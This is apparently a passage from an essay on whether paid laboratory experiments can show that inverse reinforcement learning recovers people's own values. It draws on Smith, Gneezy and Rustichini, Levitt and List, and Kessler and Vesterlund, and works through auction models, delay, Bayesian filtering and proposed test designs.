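Suppose researchers pay people by a known rule and IRL returns the wrong reward. The rationality model may be wrong, or premise 1 may be false because the participants misunderstood the rule or hardly cared about the money. Philosophers call this ambiguity the Duhem–Quine problem. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, explains that an experiment always tests a theory together with auxiliary assumptions, for instance that the payments are large enough, the instructions are clear and the participants are suitable. A failure shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

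Smith considers the common complaint, made when a theory fails a test, that the payments were too small. Suppose the experimenter repeats the test with larger ones. If the theory fails again, a defender can ask for payments that are larger still, so no result will ever count against it. If the theory passes at ten times the original pay, it still did not predict that ten times would be enough. Smith thinks it a minor scandal that economists make this complaint when their own models predict the same best choice at any stakes.

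The Boltzmann model's failure is harder to blame on small payments, because the model predicts how errors should fall as payments rise. Anyone who makes that argument has to show that one β fits the results at both levels of pay, and no single β fitted the card problems in Nairobi.

Physicists face the same problem. Smith recalls that Walter Kaufmann published measurements of electrons in 1905 that seemed to refute Einstein's special theory of relativity. Einstein accepted Kaufmann's calculations and agreed that the deviations were larger than the margin of error. But he said only more varied observations could show whether the theory was wrong or the experiment had an unrecognised flaw. Alfred Bucherer later improved the technique and got results that supported Einstein.

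Smith thinks experimenters handle the problem sensibly in practice, by running a new experiment to test the assumption they doubt. For premise 1, they can change which route pays best and see whether participants switch, as in the example of the walker who steps right by rote. This check doesn't depend on the rationality model the researchers want to test. A comprehension quiz is weaker evidence because, as Smith notes, participants pass it by giving the answers the experimenter wants.

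### When payment displaces other motives

Premise 1 also assumes that payment adds a motive without changing the others. *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini 1998, published in a journal in 2000) tested this with 160 students at the University of Haifa. Every student received 60 shekels for turning up and tried to solve 50 problems from a university entrance test, chosen so that the score would depend mostly on effort. The four groups differed only in what they earned for each right answer.

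| Payment for each right answer | Average number right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekels (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

The students did worse for a tiny payment than for none, and so did pairs of high-school students who collected for charity door to door. On average, unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels, pairs paid 1 per cent of what they collected brought in 154, and pairs paid 10 per cent brought in 219.

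Neither drop is strong evidence, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. Much of the drop in the quiz came from students who barely tried. With the tiny payment, 11 of 40 students got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with 6 of 40 without payment and none with the larger payments.

Other evidence is mixed. *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (Chao, 2017) studied a similar effect in donors, and a replication project recorded a successful repeat in 2024. But in The MIT Press Reader's *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, the economist Constança Esteves-Sorenson describes a test, modelled on the field's classic experiment, that found no evidence that pay undermines performance. Esteves-Sorenson adds that many earlier studies were small and that their results depend on which outcome the researchers measured.

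Gneezy and Rustichini point out that Smith's requirement of dominance assumes that motives such as boredom and pride stay the same whatever the payment. If payment changes these motives, a researcher can't treat the participant's full reward as the payment plus a fixed remainder.

Paying enough seems to secure premise 1, since the students did best for 1 and 3 shekels, but it doesn't help with premise 3. A meta-analysis of 40 years of research, *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, found that interest in the task mattered less to performance when pay depended directly on performance. Pay must depend on performance in this way to meet Smith's requirement of salience. So experimenters secure premise 1 by creating conditions in which people's own motives matter less. They then have to argue that people choose the same way when those motives are the only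 ones they have.

### Two models that pass the same test

Even when IRL recovers the paid reward, as premise 2 requires, the rationality model may be wrong. Smith gives an example from first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. The experimenter tells each bidder the item's value to them, v, which is drawn at random from a uniform distribution. Bidders tend to bid a constant fraction of v.

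One explanation is that they dislike risk. Such a bidder chooses the bid b that maximises

(v − b)^r × G(b)

where G(b) is the chance that b wins, and r is below 1 for someone who dislikes risk. If there are N bidders like this, the equilibrium bid is

b = v × (N − 1) / (N − 1 + r)

With four bidders and r = 0.5, everyone should bid 6/7 of their value. Risk-neutral bidders (r = 1) should bid 3/4.

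Another explanation is that bidders care only about their average profit but are pessimistic about winning. They treat a chance of G as if it were G^(1/r), so when r is 0.5, a 50 per cent chance counts as 25 per cent. These bidders maximise

(v − b) × G(b)^(1/r)

This is the first expression raised to the power 1/r, so the same bid maximises both. An observer who sees a bid of $6 will correctly infer from either model that the item is worth $7 to the bidder.

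The models make different predictions about other choices. Take a coin toss that pays $90 or $10. The bidder who dislikes risk, whose utility is the square root of the money, would value the toss at $40. The pessimist, who counts on the $10 and treats the chance of the other $80 as 25 per cent, would value it at $30. Smith adds that infinitely many mixtures of the two explanations fit the same bids. A successful recovery therefore supports every model that yields the right answer in the tested tasks, and these models may yield different answers about someone's job or insurance.

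Success also depends on how many rewards the method has to choose between. With the coloured tiles there were only eight, so a random guess would have been right an eighth of the time. A rationality model good enough to tell eight rewards apart may not be good enough to find the weights of hundreds of features.

### What a paid task leaves out

A paid reward is simpler than most of the things people want. Some errors may appear only when the missing complications are there.

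| A paid reward | People's own values | An error that paid tasks may not provoke |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter states it | People may have to work out what they want | Misjudging what they will enjoy |
| It stays the same throughout | Wants change with mood, hunger and experience | Acting on a passing mood |
| It arrives soon | Some goals take years | Giving in to temptation |
| It comes in one currency | Goals conflict and have no agreed exchange rate | Putting off the choice |
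| It depends on the participant's own earnings | Other people and moral rules matter too | Doing what looks good instead of what seems right |

Weakness of will is an error that a model can miss while passing every paid test. Suppose someone follows the Boltzmann model with a β of 1 per dollar, except that they multiply the value of anything that happens later by 0.7. The experimenter pays them a week after each task. Since all the payments come later, the person multiplies them all by 0.7 and behaves exactly like a patient person with a β of 0.7. A researcher who fits that β will recover the paid rewards correctly.

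At home, this person decides each night whether to watch another episode of a series. The pleasure is immediate and worth $8 to them. Being tired the next day is as bad for them as losing $10, but at night they treat it as a loss of only $7. They therefore watch the episode 73 per cent of the time. An observer who reuses the β of 0.7 will infer that the episode is worth $1.43 more to them than going to bed, when over the two days it is worth $2 less. One could argue that their valuation at night is the right one, but an observer whose model leaves out delay won't notice that the two valuations differ.

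Short sessions can also make a temporary response look permanent. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, describe a field experiment in which Gneezy and List gave some workers unexpectedly generous pay. These workers worked considerably harder than the others for the first few hours, but no harder over the following days. A typical laboratory session would have ended before the effect wore off.

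To describe social and moral motives, Levitt and List write a person's utility as

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here W is the value of the money that action a brings when the stakes are v. M is the moral satisfaction or discomfort that the action brings, which also depends on social norms n and on how closely others are watching, s. Participants know that an experimenter is watching, so s is usually higher in the laboratory than in an ordinary shop. A researcher who leaves s out of the model will mistake some of its effect for kindness.

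An experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber shows how easily this can happen. It used the dictator game, in which one player decides alone how much of a sum to share with another. When people could avoid the game, many who would otherwise have shared opted out, and some paid to do so. An observer who had seen only the sharing would have concluded that they liked to share.

### The wider dispute over laboratory findings

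Economists have long argued about a broader version of premise 3. In 1980, Smith called it parallelism, the principle that what holds in the laboratory also holds elsewhere under similar conditions. He compared it to astronomers' assumption that physical laws are the same everywhere, and quoted the astronomer Harlow Shapley in support. Levitt and List quote the same line from Shapley, but argue that people, unlike decaying uranium, may behave differently when someone is watching.

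Smith had two replies to critics who call experiments unrealistic. First, if the theory also omits the feature that the experiment leaves out, the critics should blame the theory as much as the experiment. Second, their complaint is speculation unless they produce field data that show a difference. The first reply applies to IRL, since the Boltzmann formula has no term for who provides the reward. Anyone who thinks that payment matters must think the formula is incomplete. On the second, the mug experiments provide evidence of a difference between paid values and people's own, although they too took place in classrooms, not in the field.

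Levitt and List identify five influences on behaviour in the laboratory besides money: moral considerations, scrutiny, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, summarise a reply by the economist Colin Camerer, who argued that these influences make less difference than Levitt and List suggest and that experimenters can adjust most of them if necessary. He also argued that an experiment about general principles doesn't have to predict behaviour in any particular place, whereas one meant to guide policy does. Al-Ubaydli and List, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, responded that nobody can draw strong conclusions until there are more field experiments that bridge the laboratory and the world outside it.

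Camerer's distinction doesn't protect the argument for IRL, because IRL is meant to find out what particular people want. His evidence about parameters is more relevant. He found that estimates of loss aversion and impatience differ about as much between two laboratories, or between two field studies, as between a laboratory and the field. So laboratory estimates may not be especially misleading, but reusing a single estimate elsewhere is risky whether it came from the laboratory or the field.

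List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, cites similar evidence about experimental design. Huber and colleagues randomly assigned thousands of people to different designs for studying whether competition affects moral behaviour. The results varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error.

List's main argument is that laboratory and field experiments need each other. He divides the gap between a laboratory result and the result in an ordinary market into four parts:

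gap = Δ(people) + Δ(environment) + Δ(awareness) + Δ(participation)

The second part includes the difference between induced and natural values. A researcher can remove the parts in stages by recruiting people from the market, then using real goods and stakes, and then running the experiment without telling the participants. Comparing the results at each stage shows how much each change matters.

This works for the effect of a price cut, because the final experiment measures that effect in the market itself. Inferred values can't be checked this way. A shop can count how many more mugs it sells at a lower price, but it can't observe what a mug is worth to the buyer. List acknowledges a related limit of experiments in ordinary markets. If behaviour there departs from a theory's prediction, the researcher can't tell whether the theory is wrong about people or about the conditions they face.

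### Direction and size

Kessler and Vesterlund think much of the dispute comes from confusing two standards, whether an effect has the same direction outside the laboratory and whether it has the same size. The philosopher Francesco Guala defines a laboratory finding as externally valid if the factor that caused an effect in the experiment also causes it in other circumstances of interest. This definition requires only that the effect have the same direction.

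To distinguish the size of an effect from its direction, Kessler and Vesterlund write an outcome as Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) and suppose that an experimenter changes X₁. The size of the effect carries over in general only if Y changes in proportion to X₁ and the other factors don't alter that effect. The direction carries over under the much weaker condition that Y always rises with X₁, or always falls, whatever the values of the other factors. They say that both sides, Levitt and List included, largely agree that directions carry over.

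Some laboratory results, however, have reversed in the field. In laboratory experiments, charities raised more money from auctions in which everybody pays their bid than from other methods, but in field studies they raised less, because many people chose not to take part. Sellers also earned less from falling-price auctions than from sealed-bid auctions in the laboratory, but more in a field study. A later laboratory experiment traced this difference to how fast the price fell, which was about 1 or 2 per cent a second in the earlier laboratory auctions and 5 per cent a day in the field. Kessler and Vesterlund attribute these reversals to features that the first experiments happened to leave out, rather than to laboratory methods as such, but paid tests of IRL leave out people's own values on purpose.

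IRL also needs to estimate how strongly people like or dislike things, not just which things they like or dislike. City planners can't decide whether a dry path is worth building just from knowing that walkers dislike mud. And when two preferences conflict, misjudging their strength can lead to the wrong conclusion about which option is better for the person. The observer of the late-night viewer could know that people enjoy television and dislike being tired, and still wrongly conclude that this person was better off watching.

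### Do people have values to recover?

Premise 4 is false if people have no settled values until somebody asks about them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence for this view in the early 1970s. A 90 per cent chance of $10 and a 10 per cent chance of $90 both pay $9 on average. With pairs like this, many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments, but in 1979 they reported that these preference reversals persisted with real payments and careful controls.

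Slovic and Lichtenstein came to think that people often construct their preferences while answering. A question about price draws attention to the size of the prize, while a choice between two gambles draws attention to the chances of winning. An observer who learned from prices would therefore rank the long shot above the safer gamble, and one who learned from choices would rank it below. If preferences are constructed, there may be no underlying ranking to show which observer is right.

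Plott later proposed that people have stable preferences but must discover them, and that they need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they act on them consistently. On this view, their first answers are impulsive and shouldn't count for much.

These views make different predictions about practice. Suppose one group practises by pricing gambles and another by choosing between them. If people discover their preferences, the two groups should end up with similar rankings. If people construct their preferences, each group may become consistent around a different ranking. The evidence about ownership is mixed. Plott's view fits the finding that experienced traders no longer favour what they already have, but not the finding that people kept asking more to sell lotteries than they offered to buy them, even after practice. Ordinary paid tasks can't show which view is right, because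 the experimenter sets each token's value in advance.

Values can also depend on the available options. In the usual dictator game, players give away about 20 per cent of the money on average. Levitt and List report that players gave little when the rules also allowed them to take money from the other person. A researcher who assumed that players put a fixed weight on the other person's earnings would infer that they were generous in one game and selfish in the other. Kessler and Vesterlund doubt that one measure of generosity can predict all of someone's giving. They compare doing so to predicting a shopper's demand for every product from their demand for one.

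IRL would still have some use if preferences were constructed. A program could treat the question and the options as part of the state and infer a separate reward for each context. But it would then need data from every context, so the reward function would be much less useful in new situations.

### A paid test as a filter

Paid tests can be useful even if premises 3 and 4 are doubtful. The economist Arthur Schram, whom Kessler and Vesterlund quote, compares a laboratory to a wind tunnel. Engineers don't put passengers in a new aeroplane just because its design survives the tunnel, but they have good reason to worry about one that crashes there. Similarly, if a rationality model can't recover a simple reward that people understand and want, it is unlikely to recover more complicated ones.

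Some invented numbers show what such a filter can do. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of working for people's own values. If it does, it has a 95 per cent chance of passing a paid test. If it doesn't, it has a 60 per cent chance of passing anyway. Bayes' rule gives

P(works | pass) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.40

P(works | fail) = (0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.05

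A pass raises the probability only from 30 to 40 per cent, but a failure lowers it to 5 per cent. An engineer with ten candidate models could reasonably drop those that fail, but shouldn't yet trust the ones that pass.

These results depend on the pass rates, as two variations on the same example show.

| Test | Working models that pass | Other models that pass | Chance of working after a pass | After a failure |
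|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Harder | 95% | 20% | 67% | 3% |
| Doubtful payments or instructions | 70% | 60% | 33% | 24% |

In the last row, premise 1 is in doubt, so good models often fail because participants weren't pursuing the reward. Neither result then changes the probability much. This is a consequence of the Duhem–Quine problem, and a reason to check that participants understand the payment rule and care about the money before testing any model.

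Repeating the same kind of test provides less evidence than running independent tests. A model that passes because the task involves no temptation will also pass the next nine tasks that involve none. Ten passes in the original test would raise the probability from 30 to 98 per cent if the results were independent, so the actual increase is smaller.

The filter can also reject a good model. Suppose a model predicts that owners ask more than twice what an object is worth to non-owners. It would fail with tokens even if it were right about mugs. That failure counts heavily against a model meant to apply to every reward, but not against one meant only for possessions that people want to keep.

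### Designs that narrow the gap

Smith recommends that when a theory passes a test, experimenters make the test harder until they find where it fails. For rationality models, they can do this by adding the complications that come with people's own values one at a time.

Delay is the easiest to add. If the experimenter gave the late-night viewer some payments immediately and others a week later, a model that ignores delay would fail. But people can save cash, so receiving it today doesn't mean enjoying it today. A stronger test would let people choose between watching videos and doing a dull task, with each minute of the task paid the following week. The experimenter would know the pay, but not how much each person enjoyed the videos. To get round this, the experimenter could ask people the day before how much pay would make them want the videos blocked, then measure how much it takes to keep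 them working when the videos are in front of them. A difference between the two amounts could be a sign of temptation, though people may also have misjudged how dull the task would be.

Experimenters can also induce values that participants are uncertain about at first. Participants could trade objects whose cash value depends on shape and colour, and learn the rule from examples, much as people learn which foods they like. Half could practise by stating prices and half by making choices. Because the experimenter sets the values, researchers could check whether practice leads both groups to discover them. If not, practice would be a poor guarantee that people had discovered their own values.

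Researchers can also add a known payment to a choice that people already make for their own reasons. They still don't know the whole reward, but they know exactly how much it has changed. Suppose the late-night viewer agrees to pay a $1 fine for each extra episode. If the fine is due the following week, the viewer will watch 57 per cent of the time instead of 73. The observer with a β of 0.7 will correctly infer that watching has become $1 less attractive, and the model will pass. But the observer still overestimates the value of an episode by $3.43. This error is the same with and without the fine, so it cancels out of the comparison. If the fine is due immediately, the viewer will watch half the time. The observer will then infer a change of $1.43, and the model will fail.

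Such a test needs fines or bonuses at several delays, and these must not alter the motives the researcher wants to measure. In a 1971 experiment described by Gneezy and Rustichini, Edward Deci paid some students to solve a puzzle they had earlier played with freely. Once the payments stopped, these students spent less time on the puzzle than students who had never been paid. It would therefore be safer to record people's choices before introducing fines or bonuses, and to keep a comparison group that never faces them.
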